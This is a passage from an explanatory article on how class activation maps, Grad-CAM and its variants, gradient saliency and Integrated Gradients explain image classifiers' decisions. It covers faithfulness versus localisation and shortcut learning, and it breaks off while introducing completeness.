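# Class activation maps, gradient saliency and learned masks: what each shows about an image classifier's decision

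## How an image classifier decides, and what a heat map claims

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as cow, sheep and dog, or three kinds of brain tumour. Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks. Training sets their millions of numerical weights, but nobody can read the reasons for a particular decision directly off those weights. Researchers have built methods called interpreters, which take a trained classifier and one image and return a heat map. The heat map gives each pixel or region a number that expresses how much it mattered to the decision. Heat maps are also called saliency maps or attribution maps.

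Class activation mapping, gradient saliency and learned masks are three families of interpreter. They are based on different definitions of what makes a region matter, so they can produce different maps for the same decision even when none of the maps contains an error.

All three methods developed around one kind of network, the convolutional neural network. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), in the Stanford lecture *Image Classification with CNNs*, write that these networks dominated computer vision from roughly 2012 to 2020 and that transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate every patch to every other, have taken over since 2021. This slightly overstates the change, since *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, still counts convolutional networks as a cornerstone of the field alongside transformers.

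### From pixels to a decision

A digital image is a grid of numbers. Each pixel usually has three, for red, green and blue, and each runs from 0 to 255. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, is therefore 150,528 numbers.

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called the kernel, across this block. At each position it multiplies each weight by the number underneath, adds up the products and writes the sum into a new grid. This grid, called a feature map, holds the responses of one learned detector at every place in the image. Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images* gives a small example. The image has six rows and eight columns, with the middle four columns black (0) and the rest white (1), and the kernel is the pair (1, −1). Where both pixels under the kernel are the same color, the products cancel and the output is 0. Moving from left to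 right, the output is 1 where white changes to black and −1 where black changes to white, so the feature map marks vertical edges. The kernel can also be learned instead of designed. In the same tutorial, training from random weights with only the image and the desired output gives a kernel of about (1.04, −0.93) after ten steps.

Real layers work the same way but with more numbers. In Li and colleagues' example, a 5 × 5 kernel on a 32 × 32 colour image covers 75 numbers at a time and produces a 28 × 28 feature map. Six kernels produce six maps, and each kernel in the next layer runs over all six at once.

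A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, usually follows a convolution. It replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In the edge example, it would keep the white-to-black edge and erase the other one. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to one large weighted sum of the pixels, so extra layers would add nothing.

The receptive field of an entry in a feature map is the set of pixels that can affect it. With 2 × 2 kernels, an entry in the first layer depends on four pixels and an entry in the second on nine. The field grows with depth, so first-layer kernels often respond to oriented edges and colour contrasts, while deeper ones tend to respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters.

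Pooling layers shrink the maps. Max pooling keeps only the largest number in each small block, often 2 × 2, which halves the height and width; average pooling keeps the mean. Little of the original resolution is left by the last convolutional layer. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015), which introduced class activation mapping, gives GoogLeNet's final grid as 7 × 7.

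The network then has to turn these small maps into a decision. Many networks use global average pooling, which reduces each final feature map to a single mean, and a last layer that multiplies each mean by a weight for the class and adds up the results. Others pass the maps through fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. Either way the result is one number per class, the class score, or logit. A class score can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

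P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_j exp(S_j)

Here S_c is the score of class c, and the sum in the denominator runs over all classes. Suppose the scores are 5 for cow, 3 for sheep and 1 for dog. Softmax gives cow a probability of about 0.87. If a change to the image lowers the sheep score to 1 and leaves the cow score at 5, the probability of cow rises to about 0.96, although the evidence for a cow has not increased.

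An explanation method can target either the class score or the softmax probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which introduced gradient saliency, uses the class score. Simonyan and colleagues had first tried to generate images that maximise a class, and saw that an optimiser can raise the probability just by lowering the other classes' scores. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017), which proposed learned masks, minimises the softmax probability. Its masks can therefore highlight a region partly because removing it raises a rival class's score.

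### What a gradient is here

The derivative of the class score with respect to one pixel value is the rate at which the score changes as that value changes. If the derivative is 0.02, raising the value by 1 raises the score by about 0.02. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one for each of the 150,528 pixel values in the photograph.

Training also uses gradients, but it computes them with respect to the weights, keeping the images fixed, and then adjusts the weights. To interpret a classifier, one holds the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the image or a feature map inside the network. Both use backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the output back towards the input and computes every derivative in a single pass.

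A gradient describes the network only for images very close to a given one, where it approximates the network as a weighted sum of pixels with the derivatives as weights. This approximation can quickly become inaccurate as the image changes. For example, a ReLU with a clearly negative input still outputs zero after a tiny change to the pixels, so the derivative through it is zero, even if a large change to the same pixels would activate it and alter the score substantially.

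### What a heat map is, and three questions behind it

To display a heat map, software turns its numbers into colours, typically red for high and blue for low, and overlays them semi-transparently on the photograph. Each map is for one image and one class, so the same picture of a farmyard has one map for "cow" and another for "sheep", whichever label the classifier returned.

Some interpreters produce a value for every pixel. Those that read the last convolutional layer produce only one value for each cell in that layer, so the software has to enlarge the grid to the size of the image, usually by interpolating between neighbouring cells. The result looks smooth and detailed, but enlargement adds no information. When a 14 × 14 grid is enlarged to fit a 224 × 224 photograph, each cell still stands for a patch of 16 × 16 pixels. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated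 Data* (2026) reports this limit in photographs of hands, where the 14 × 14 maps identify the region that distinguishes one sign from another but cannot resolve the boundaries of single fingers. A cell's receptive field is also normally much larger than its patch, so a bright cell's value may come from pixels some way outside the area it colours.

The numbers in a heat map mean different things depending on the method. Class activation mapping shows where in the image the last convolutional layer's evidence for the class lies. Gradient saliency shows which pixels would change the class score most if someone altered them slightly. Learned masks show which region decides the outcome when someone removes it or removes everything else.

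Fong and Vedaldi argue that the meaning of an explanation depends largely on what kind of change to the input it is based on. The three families of methods differ in this respect. Gradient saliency measures how the score responds to tiny changes in pixel values. Learned masks show the effect of removing whole regions, which raises the problem of what to put in their place. Class activation mapping leaves the image unchanged and uses quantities that the network computed to produce the score.

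In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, Phang, Park and Geras (2020) divide the methods differently, sorting nearly all of them into gradient-based and masking-based ones. They put Grad-CAM, which generalises class activation mapping by using gradients to weight the feature maps, in the first group. That fits how Grad-CAM is computed, but it belongs with class activation mapping if methods are grouped by the question they answer.

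### Shortcuts, and what an auditor wants

Here, an auditor is anyone who checks whether a classifier decides on acceptable grounds, such as a hospital physicist, a regulator, or the engineer who trained the network. Test accuracy does not show whether the grounds are acceptable, because a classifier can give the right answer for the wrong reason.

The usual wrong reason is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no connection to the task. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement but failed when the positions were swapped, because it had learned where the shapes were rather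 than what they looked like. Tests on images of the same kind could not have distinguished between at least three rules that fitted the original data: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

Geirhos and colleagues also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital system with near-perfect accuracy, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. By combining this with how common pneumonia was at each hospital, it could make reasonably good predictions even though it had learned little about the disease.

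An auditor of that classifier would want a heat map that highlights the token. The auditor could then spot the problem by looking at the picture, without first collecting scans from a new hospital. But the map can at best show where the evidence lies, and the auditor still has to judge whether that evidence is acceptable. Geirhos and colleagues likewise say that what counts as the intended solution depends on who is judging. Grass, for example, is a shortcut in a cow detector but good evidence in a pasture detector.

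A location alone may also not identify the feature a classifier uses. Standard networks rely heavily on texture, and Geirhos and colleagues show a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin that such networks label as an elephant. A map that highlights the animal's flank could come from a classifier that uses its outline or from one that uses only its skin.

### Faithfulness is not localisation

Researchers judge heat maps by two different standards, and mixing them causes much confusion. Faithfulness is how well the map marks what the classifier uses. A strict version, from *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), requires the map to identify every region that substantially influences the output, and no others. Localisation is how well the map marks the object a person would point to, whether or not the classifier uses it.

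If a tumour classifier relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the scan, a map that highlights the tumour has perfect localisation but no faithfulness, and would falsely reassure an auditor. The auditor needs a map that highlights the tag, even though it would score zero for localisation.

Localisation is much easier to measure than faithfulness. A radiologist outlines the tumour once, and a program measures how much of the heat falls inside the outline. Researchers have no such reference for faithfulness, because nobody knows in advance what the network uses. They have to intervene, typically by removing or restoring pixels in the order the map ranks them and watching how the output changes. The result depends partly on what they put in place of the removed pixels.

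*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) compares several heat maps for a detector of AI-made images and finds that their ranking by faithfulness does not match any of their rankings by localisation. One map passes the faithfulness control but scores lower than a random map on overlap with the annotated regions.

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) measured localisation and faithfulness on 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients. They compared ordinary training with a variant that rewards the network when its Grad-CAM maps stay consistent as the image is flipped or shifted. The variant raised the share of scans whose hottest pixel lay inside the tumour from 27% to 36%. Of three faithfulness tests, one favoured the variant, one favoured ordinary training, and one was a tie. The study covers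 one dataset, one network design and one random seed, so it is weak evidence about the training method in general, but it shows that a gain in localisation need not bring a gain in faithfulness.

The same scans show that an auditor cannot tell from a localisation score whether a classifier uses the tumour. Under ordinary training, the network classified about 95% of the pituitary tumours correctly, but the hottest pixel fell inside the tumour in only 7% of those scans. Earlier work had found that tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from cues outside the tumour, including the anatomy visible in the slices chosen for it. The classifier may therefore be using a shortcut, and the maps may be correctly highlighting regions outside the tumour. Or the classifier may be using the tumour and the maps may be missing it, which can easily happen with a small target on a grid of about 12 × 12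 cells. Akter and colleagues leave open which explanation is correct.

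## Class activation mapping: where the last layer's evidence lies

Akter and colleagues made their brain-scan maps with Grad-CAM, a generalisation of class activation mapping (CAM). CAM itself applies to networks that end in global average pooling and one layer of class weights. In these networks, the class score is a sum over the cells of the last convolutional layer, and the heat map shows how much each cell contributes to that sum. In CAM, a region matters if the cells over it add to the class score.

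### The class score as a sum over cells

Zhou and colleagues write f_k(x, y) for the value of feature map k at cell (x, y) of the last convolutional layer. The pooled value of feature map k is

F_k = Σ_{x,y} f_k(x, y)

Average pooling would also divide by the number of cells, but this only changes the scale. With w_k^c as the weight of feature map k for class c, the class score is

S_c = Σ_k w_k^c F_k = Σ_k w_k^c Σ_{x,y} f_k(x, y)

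The order of the two sums makes no difference to the total. Summing over the feature maps first gives

S_c = Σ_{x,y} M_c(x, y), where M_c(x, y) = Σ_k w_k^c f_k(x, y)

M_c is the class activation map. Zhou and colleagues set the final layer's constant term, the bias, to zero because it has almost no effect on accuracy. In a network that keeps its bias, spreading it evenly over the cells doesn't change the map's pattern.

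Suppose the last layer has four cells and two feature maps. The first feature map responds to horns and has the values (4, 1, 0, 0), and the second responds to grass and has the values (0, 0, 2, 3). If the weights for cow are 1 and 0.5, the cow map is (4, 1, 1, 1.5), which adds up to the cow score of 7.5. If the weights for sheep are −0.5 and 1, the sheep map is (−2, −0.5, 2, 3), which adds up to 2.5. The sheep map shows that the horns lower the sheep score by 2 in the first cell and by 0.5 in the second.

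The best argument for CAM is that this split is exact. It also requires no choice of what to put in place of removed pixels, and it takes a single pass through the network. An auditor who sees that the two horn cells supply 5 of the 7.5 points is seeing the last step of the network's own calculation.

### From cells to pixels

The map is exact only at the last layer. Enlarging it to fit the photograph assumes that each cell's evidence comes from the patch underneath it, which the derivation does not support.

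Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, tested how far this assumption holds. Karjauv restates the split more generally: an image's class scores are the average of the scores the final layer would give each cell separately. This is also true of transformers that pool their patches before one linear layer. Karjauv therefore applied the final layer to every cell of five trained networks and recorded the highest-scoring class in each. The test images came from ImageNet, the field's standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, and had boxes drawn around the labelled objects.

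In the two transformer-based networks, at least one cell outside the object's box scored the object's class highest in 89% of images for Swin and 90% for MaxViT. When Karjauv covered the object, the figures fell to 36% and 38%. So in many images the "background" evidence had come from the object, because transformers pass information between all patches before pooling. A class activation map for such a network can highlight a patch of sky because there is a bird elsewhere in the picture. The three convolutional networks started lower, at 35% to 55%, and fell less, to between 25% and 35%. Covering an object also makes the image unnatural, so the exact size of these drops is uncertain, but that alone is unlikely to explain the transformers' falls of more than 50 points.

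Karjauv's scores also show that averaging can hide local evidence for the right class when the rest of the image outweighs it. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, MaxViT labelled only 23% of images correctly, but the right class scored highest in at least one cell in 57% of images. One cell among many is a lenient criterion, but a map for a class that the network did not choose can still reveal such evidence.

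### The original localisation test

Zhou and colleagues tested how well CAM located objects. They removed the fully connected layers from three networks, added a convolutional layer, global average pooling and a new final layer, and trained the modified networks on ImageNet's class labels. To turn a map into a box, they kept the cells above 20% of the map's maximum and drew a rectangle around the largest connected region. Each network made five guesses per image, and an image counted as an error unless one guess had the right class and a box that sufficiently overlapped the true one.

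Boxes from the pooled GoogLeNet, which was trained without any boxes, had an error of 43.0% on the validation images, compared with 50.6% for boxes from gradient saliency on the ordinary GoogLeNet. On the test set, with a more elaborate way of choosing boxes, the pooled network's error fell to 37.1%, close to the 34.2% of AlexNet, an older network trained with boxes. GoogLeNet trained with boxes had a much lower error of 26.7%.

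Changing the architecture usually reduced classification accuracy by 1 to 2 points, according to Zhou and colleagues. This fits GoogLeNet, whose top-5 error rose from 11.3% to 13.2%. AlexNet lost far more accuracy, with top-1 error rising from 42.6% to 51.1%, and they had to add two convolutional layers to recover most of it.

This test shows that networks trained only on labels often use evidence from the object, and that the last layer retains the object's rough location. It measures localisation, so it cannot show that CAM is faithful.

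### Grad-CAM

CAM needs a single weight from each feature map to each class, and many networks have no such weight. In VGG-16, for example, several fully connected layers lie between the last feature maps and the class scores. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) replaces the missing weight with a gradient, which can be computed for any differentiable network. The method has three steps.

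1. Choose a class and compute the derivative of its score with respect to every cell of every feature map in the last convolutional layer.
2. Average these derivatives over the Z cells of each feature map to get one weight per map: α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_{x,y} ∂S_c/∂f_k(x, y).
3. Add up the weighted feature maps and set negative results to zero: L_c(x, y) = ReLU(Σ_k α_k^c f_k(x, y)).

The network needs no changes or retraining. The target can also be something other than a class score, such as the probability of a word in a caption.

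When average pooling and one linear layer follow the feature maps, Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM except for a constant factor and a ReLU. Each cell then affects the class score only through the mean of its feature map, so the derivative of the score with respect to every cell in map k is w_k^c/Z. Grad-CAM's weight α_k^c is the average of these derivatives, so it is also w_k^c/Z. The factor 1/Z disappears when the software rescales the map for display. The ReLU removes the cells that count against the class.

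The ReLU makes the maps better at locating objects. In a comparison by Selvaraju and colleagues, leaving it out raised the top-1 localisation error from 59.7% to 75.0%. But with the ReLU, the displayed values no longer add up to the class score. Rescaling loses more information, because the hottest cell is always bright red, however much it contributed to the score. In the example above, the strongest cow cell (4) and the strongest sheep cell (3) would look the same.

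On an unmodified VGG-16, Grad-CAM located objects about as well as CAM did on the retrained version. Grad-CAM's top-5 localisation error was 46.4% against CAM's 45.1%, and its top-1 localisation error was 56.5% against 57.2%. The unmodified network also classified images more accurately, with a top-1 error of 30.4% against 33.4% for the retrained one. Grad-CAM became the standard choice in large part because it doesn't require modifying and retraining the network.

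Selvaraju and colleagues also ran an early test of faithfulness by comparing maps with occlusion, which covers one patch at a time and records how much the score drops. The rank correlation over 2,510 images was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful, but both correlations are low, given that 1 would mean identical rankings.

### Where averaging goes wrong

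Averaging the gradient over a feature map is harmless when every cell has the same gradient, but it can mislead when later layers weight the cells differently. Suppose a feature map has two cells, with values 3 and 5, and the next layer gives them weights of 2 and 0. The class score is 2 × 3 + 0 × 5 = 6, and the second cell contributes nothing to it.

The gradient is (2, 0). Grad-CAM averages it to 1, multiplies the whole feature map by 1 and returns (3, 5). The heat map is therefore brightest at the second cell, which the network does not use.

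Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this problem and proposed a small change. HiResCAM skips the averaging and multiplies each cell by its own gradient:

H_c(x, y) = Σ_k ∂S_c/∂f_k(x, y) · f_k(x, y)

In the example this gives (2 × 3, 0 × 5) = (6, 0), which is correct and sums to the class score. Draelos and Carin prove that the same holds for any network with a single fully connected layer after the last feature maps. The gradient of a linear layer is its weights, so HiResCAM's products are the terms that the network adds up (apart from the bias). With two or more fully connected layers the guarantee no longer holds, because the gradient then describes the network only near its current activations.

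The difference between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM matters less often than the title of the HiResCAM paper suggests. ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet all end in average pooling and one linear layer, so Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and CAM agree at the layer that feeds the pooling. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) found almost no difference between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on MobileNetV2 and attributed this to the small 7 × 7 grid. Pooling is a better explanation, since the standard MobileNetV2 also averages its last feature maps. When the cells of a feature map affect the class score only through their mean, they all have the same gradient, whatever the grid's size.

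Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that they built without global pooling, so that the two methods could differ. They showed online workers 250 pairs of maps from the ResNet, with five workers judging each pair. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM highlight to be bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. For dogs, they judged the Grad-CAM highlight bigger in 71% of answers and the HiResCAM highlight bigger in 14%, though the result was reversed for potted plants. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly better with the objects' true outlines (31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet).

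So the less faithful method localised objects better, because its heat spread beyond the cells that the network used and happened to cover more of the object. People tend to find such a map more convincing. In medical images, the same spreading can highlight the wrong organ. Draelos and Carin show chest scans in which Grad-CAM highlights the heart and the body wall for lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlights the lung. These are selected examples, so they show that the error occurs but not how often.

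### A network that cannot use the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, turned the two-cell example into an experiment on a real classifier. They trained a network like VGG-16 on ImageNet, but permanently set to zero all the weights connecting the bottom 9 of the 14 rows of its last feature maps to the next layer. The receptive fields of the remaining rows extend some way down the image, so only the bottom 54 of 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, cannot affect the output. The network still had the right class among its top five in 87.0% of validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same design without the zeroed weights.

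They then made two sets of 100 images, each image showing two animals of the same class, one above the other. The first set joins pieces of two ImageNet photographs, and the second uses an image generator. The lower animal lies mostly in the part of the image that the network cannot use. Because the experimenters built the network, they know that any heat in that part is an error.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured the error by dividing the norm of the map in the unused part (the square root of the sum of its squared values) by the norm of the whole map. The table lists the results for eight methods, which differ mainly in how they weight the feature maps.

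| Method | How it weights a feature map | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | Average of the positive gradients, adjusted by higher derivatives | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, counting strongly active cells more | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Score-CAM | Class score after masking the image with the feature map | 19.9% | 18.5% |
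| Ablation-CAM | Drop in class score when the feature map is set to zero | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Opti-CAM | Weights optimised to keep the class score of the masked image high | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | Main pattern shared by the feature maps, whatever the class | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| HiResCAM | Separate gradient for each cell | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A uniform map, which carries no information, would score about 49% on this measure, and Eigen-CAM does no better. Grad-CAM's 22% is far better, but still far from the correct score of zero.

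Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM make the same error without using gradients, so the error comes from giving a whole feature map one weight, not from the gradient. In the two-cell example, setting the feature map to zero lowers the score from 6 to 0, a drop of 100%, so Ablation-CAM gives the map a weight of 1 and returns (3, 5), just as Grad-CAM does. According to *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025), these gradient-free methods also need a forward pass for every feature map and typically take hundreds of times longer than gradient-based ones.

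HiResCAM has a different fault in this experiment. Its map is zero at the last-layer cells that the network doesn't use, and after enlargement those cells cover the bottom 61% of the image. But only the bottom 24% has no effect on the output. The strip in between can influence the class score through the receptive fields of the upper cells, yet HiResCAM leaves it blank. The map's values are correct for the last layer's cells, but enlargement puts them in the wrong place, so a blank area doesn't prove that the classifier doesn't use that part of the image.

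The experiment shows that, on at least some architectures, a bright Grad-CAM region does not prove that the network used that region. But it tested an artificial network with fully connected layers, so it does not show that Grad-CAM makes this error on an ordinary ResNet, where its weights equal CAM's. Nor does it show that Grad-CAM's maps are unrelated to what the network has learned, since the maps change when the trained weights are randomised.

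Researchers have proposed many more variants. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers that introduce or analyse such methods. One of the most influential is LayerCAM, which multiplies each cell by its own gradient, as HiResCAM does, but sets negative gradients to zero first. It can combine the fine detail of early layers with the class evidence of later ones. Eshghi and colleagues do not identify a best method overall, because the papers use different protocols to measure faithfulness, localisation and robustness, which often makes their numbers impossible to compare.

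### Do the maps differ between classes?

A map for "cow" should show which parts of the image support that class, not just where the animal is, and it should change when the user asks about another class. Zhou and colleagues give an encouraging example in which the map for "dome" highlights the round top of a building in a photograph, and the map for "palace" highlights the flat part below it.

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, checked this more systematically. They sampled 1,000 validation images for each network and kept those it classified correctly. For each image, they made one map for the network's top class and one for its second choice, then measured how much the hottest 5% of pixels in the two maps overlapped. A method passed if a statistical test showed that the median overlap was below 50%.

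On ImageNet, Grad-CAM passed with DenseNet-201 but failed with ResNet-50, VGG-19 and ConvNeXt-Large. Ablation-CAM had the same pattern, and Score-CAM failed only on VGG-19.

Even Grad-CAM's pass on DenseNet depended on the choice of layer. Williamson and colleagues had used the last convolution, where on average fewer than 20 feature maps are active for a given class. When they moved to the normalisation layer just before the pooling, where nearly all are active, Grad-CAM failed. The last convolution supplies only some of the feature maps that DenseNet pools, so Grad-CAM failed at the layer closer to CAM's exact split of the score, which is awkward for the CAM family.

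However, two similar maps can both be correct. A network's first and second choices are often close relatives, such as two breeds of terrier, and most of the evidence for one is also evidence for the other. CAM splits the score of one class, and evidence that raises all the scores equally appears in every map even though it cannot affect the decision. An auditor who wants to know why the network chose cow over sheep should look at the difference of the two maps. Since each map adds up to its own class score, the difference adds up to the gap between them:

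S_cow − S_sheep = Σ_{x,y} [M_cow(x, y) − M_sheep(x, y)]

In the earlier example, the difference map is (6, 1.5, −1, −1.5), which sums to the gap of 5. The grass adds a little to the cow score but more to the sheep score.

*Finer-CAM* (2025) builds on this idea and explains the difference between the target class and similar classes, so that features they share drop out. Williamson and colleagues' method, CASE, subtracts from the gradient the part that it shares with the three classes the network most often confuses with the target. CASE passed the overlap test on all four networks, but this is expected because it was designed to remove shared evidence. In a more informative test, the researchers deleted the highest-scoring 5% of pixels and measured how much the network's confidence fell. On ResNet-50 it fell by 0.141 for CASE and 0.136 for Grad-CAM, which is no real difference. On VGG-19,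 confidence fell significantly more for LayerCAM and Score-CAM than for CASE, so the pixels that separate two classes are not always the ones that the classifier's confidence depends on most.

### Grad-CAM on vision transformers

Vision transformers have no convolutional feature maps, but researchers routinely apply Grad-CAM to them. A transformer represents each patch of the image as a list of numbers called a token. A 224 × 224 pixel image divided into 16 × 16 pixel patches gives 196 patch tokens. Many transformers add a class token, which gathers information from the patch tokens and is the only token passed to the final layer. To apply Grad-CAM, researchers discard the class token, arrange the patch tokens in a 14 × 14 grid and treat each position in the list of numbers as a feature map. The rest of the calculation is the same.

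The arrangement is easy, but it does not restore what made CAM exact. If the final layer takes only the class token as input, the patch tokens of the last layer have no effect on the class score, so their gradients are zero and the map is blank. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which compares classifiers of defects on silicon wafers, shows a blank Grad-CAM map for a small vision transformer and a nearly dark one for a convolutional network, a variant of ResNet-18. A classifier may still have used evidence in the image when the map is dark. For instance, the ReLU sets the entire map to zero if the weighted sum is negative in every cell, but the class can still have the highest score if the other classes score even lower.

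To avoid blank maps, users go back to an earlier layer, where the patch tokens can still influence the class token. They then have to choose the layer, decide which of several quantities inside it to treat as feature maps, and take the weights from the gradients of either the patch tokens or the class token. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts well over 100 plausible combinations for one standard model, ViT-B/16. It shows the maps from many of them for one photograph of a terrier that the model had classified correctly. Some maps highlighted the dog, some the surroundings, and some looked almost like a negative of the dog.

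The photograph shows that "we used Grad-CAM" does not identify a method when the classifier is a transformer, and that a user who tries several settings can pick whichever map looks most sensible. One photograph cannot show which combination is best, and Wall and colleagues do not claim that it does. Of 175 papers they found that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to transformers, 101 (58%) cited only work designed for convolutional networks. Only 26 (15%) justified their version or cited earlier work that had explicitly applied the method to transformers. The sample covers three publication sources, so the shares may differ elsewhere. An auditor can use a Grad-CAM map of a transformer as evidence only if it comes with the layer, quantity and weighting used to make it, preferably fixed before anyone looked at the maps.

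## Gradient saliency: which pixels the score is sensitive to

Gradient saliency methods differentiate the class score with respect to the input pixels. They treat a pixel as important if a small change to its value changes the score a lot. They do not require choosing a layer, so the procedure is the same for a convolutional network, a transformer or any other differentiable classifier.

### From a linear model to a map

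Simonyan and colleagues start with a linear classifier, whose class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant:

S_c(I) = w_c · I + b_c

Here I is the image written as one long list of pixel values, w_c holds one weight for each value, and b_c is the bias. The size of each weight shows how strongly the score depends on the corresponding pixel value.

For a deep network, they use the gradient's weighted-sum approximation near a particular image I_0, known as the first-order Taylor expansion:

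S_c(I) ≈ S_c(I_0) + w · (I − I_0), where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I_0

A colour pixel has three derivatives, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the one with the largest absolute value:

M(i, j) = max_k |∂S_c/∂I(i, j, k)|

Here i and j are the pixel's row and column, and k runs over red, green and blue.

Simonyan and colleagues also describe these as the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. Suppose one pixel has a derivative of 0.2 and another has 0.02. If the approximation held that far, raising the score by 1 would take a change of 5 brightness levels in the first pixel or 50 in the second. They expected such pixels to lie on the object, but that is a guess about how classifiers behave and doesn't follow from the definition.

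Taking the absolute value discards the sign of the derivative, which often helps with photographs. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) explain in *SmoothGrad* that a dark ball on a bright background would have negative derivatives and a bright ball on a dark background positive ones, though both are equally good evidence for "ball". Without the sign, however, a bright spot on the map may mark evidence for or against the class.

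Gradient saliency takes one backward pass, gives a value for every pixel and requires no changes to the network. It removes nothing from the image, so there are no replacement pixels to choose. The map depends only on the function the network computes, so two networks that give the same score for every possible image get the same map, even if they are built differently. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls this property implementation invariance. Grad-CAM does not guarantee it, because it uses feature maps from inside the network.

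Simonyan and colleagues used their saliency maps to locate objects, with moderate success. They took the most salient 5% of pixels as samples of the object's colours and the least salient 30% as samples of the background's. Because a map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, they used a segmentation program to find the rest from these colours, then drew a box around the result. Their top-5 localisation error in the 2013 ImageNet challenge was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winning system, which was trained for localisation. Some of their method's accuracy came from the segmentation program rather than the maps.

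The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at". This is a stronger claim than Simonyan and colleagues made, since a score can be sensitive to a pixel that contributed nothing to it. Most objections to gradient saliency come from this difference between sensitivity and contribution.

### Linear classifiers and gradient times input

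Fong and Vedaldi object that the map fails for the linear classifier that motivated it, because the gradient of a linear classifier is w_c for every image. With three pixels and weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, the map is always (2, 1, 0.5). If the pixel values are (0, 3, 4), the first pixel has the highest value on the map even though it adds nothing to the score. In a deep network, the gradient varies with the image. They argue that this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and that the problem can explain why the maps have high values in places with no obvious information.

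The standard reply is to multiply each derivative by the pixel's value. In the example, gradient times input gives (0, −3, 2), which adds up to the score of −1 (with no bias). Fong and Vedaldi show that this product is itself a gradient. If each pixel is multiplied by a mask value m, the derivative of the score with respect to m at m = 1 is the gradient times the input. It measures how the score responds as a pixel starts to fade towards zero. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero.

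When the gradient is multiplied by the pixel values, a pixel with the value zero always gets zero on the map. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If black is coded as 0, the map can never highlight the ball. In networks that subtract the average image first, as Simonyan and colleagues' did, pixels of average colour disappear instead. Multiplication also copies edges from the photograph into the map, which makes it look sharper even if the gradient has no edge there.

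I would not count the linear case as an error in the plain gradient.

A linear classifier's score is equally sensitive to a given pixel in every image. Multiplying the gradient by the input measures each pixel's contribution to the score instead of the score's sensitivity to that pixel. Contribution is closer to what class activation mapping measures.

### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

Strong evidence can appear dark on a gradient map because the gradient can be zero where the evidence is strong. This happens when a unit saturates, meaning that further evidence no longer changes its output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), whose output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x produced the whole output. Multiplying the gradient by the input still gives zero. The gradient is also zero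 at a ReLU that is switched off, although *Not Just a Black Box* points out that the ReLU's zero output can still carry information.

Integrated Gradients avoids this by measuring the gradient at many points instead of one. The user picks a baseline image x′, often all black, and the method follows the straight line from the baseline to the real image x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S_c(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

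As α goes from 0 to 1, the photograph brightens from black to normal. The integral averages the derivative for pixel i over all these images, and the factor in front multiplies that average by how much the pixel's value changed. Software replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, each with its own gradient computation. With a single step and a baseline of zero, the method reduces to gradient times input, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes.

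The main attraction is a property called completeness:

Σ_i IG_i(x) = S_c(x) − S_c(x′)

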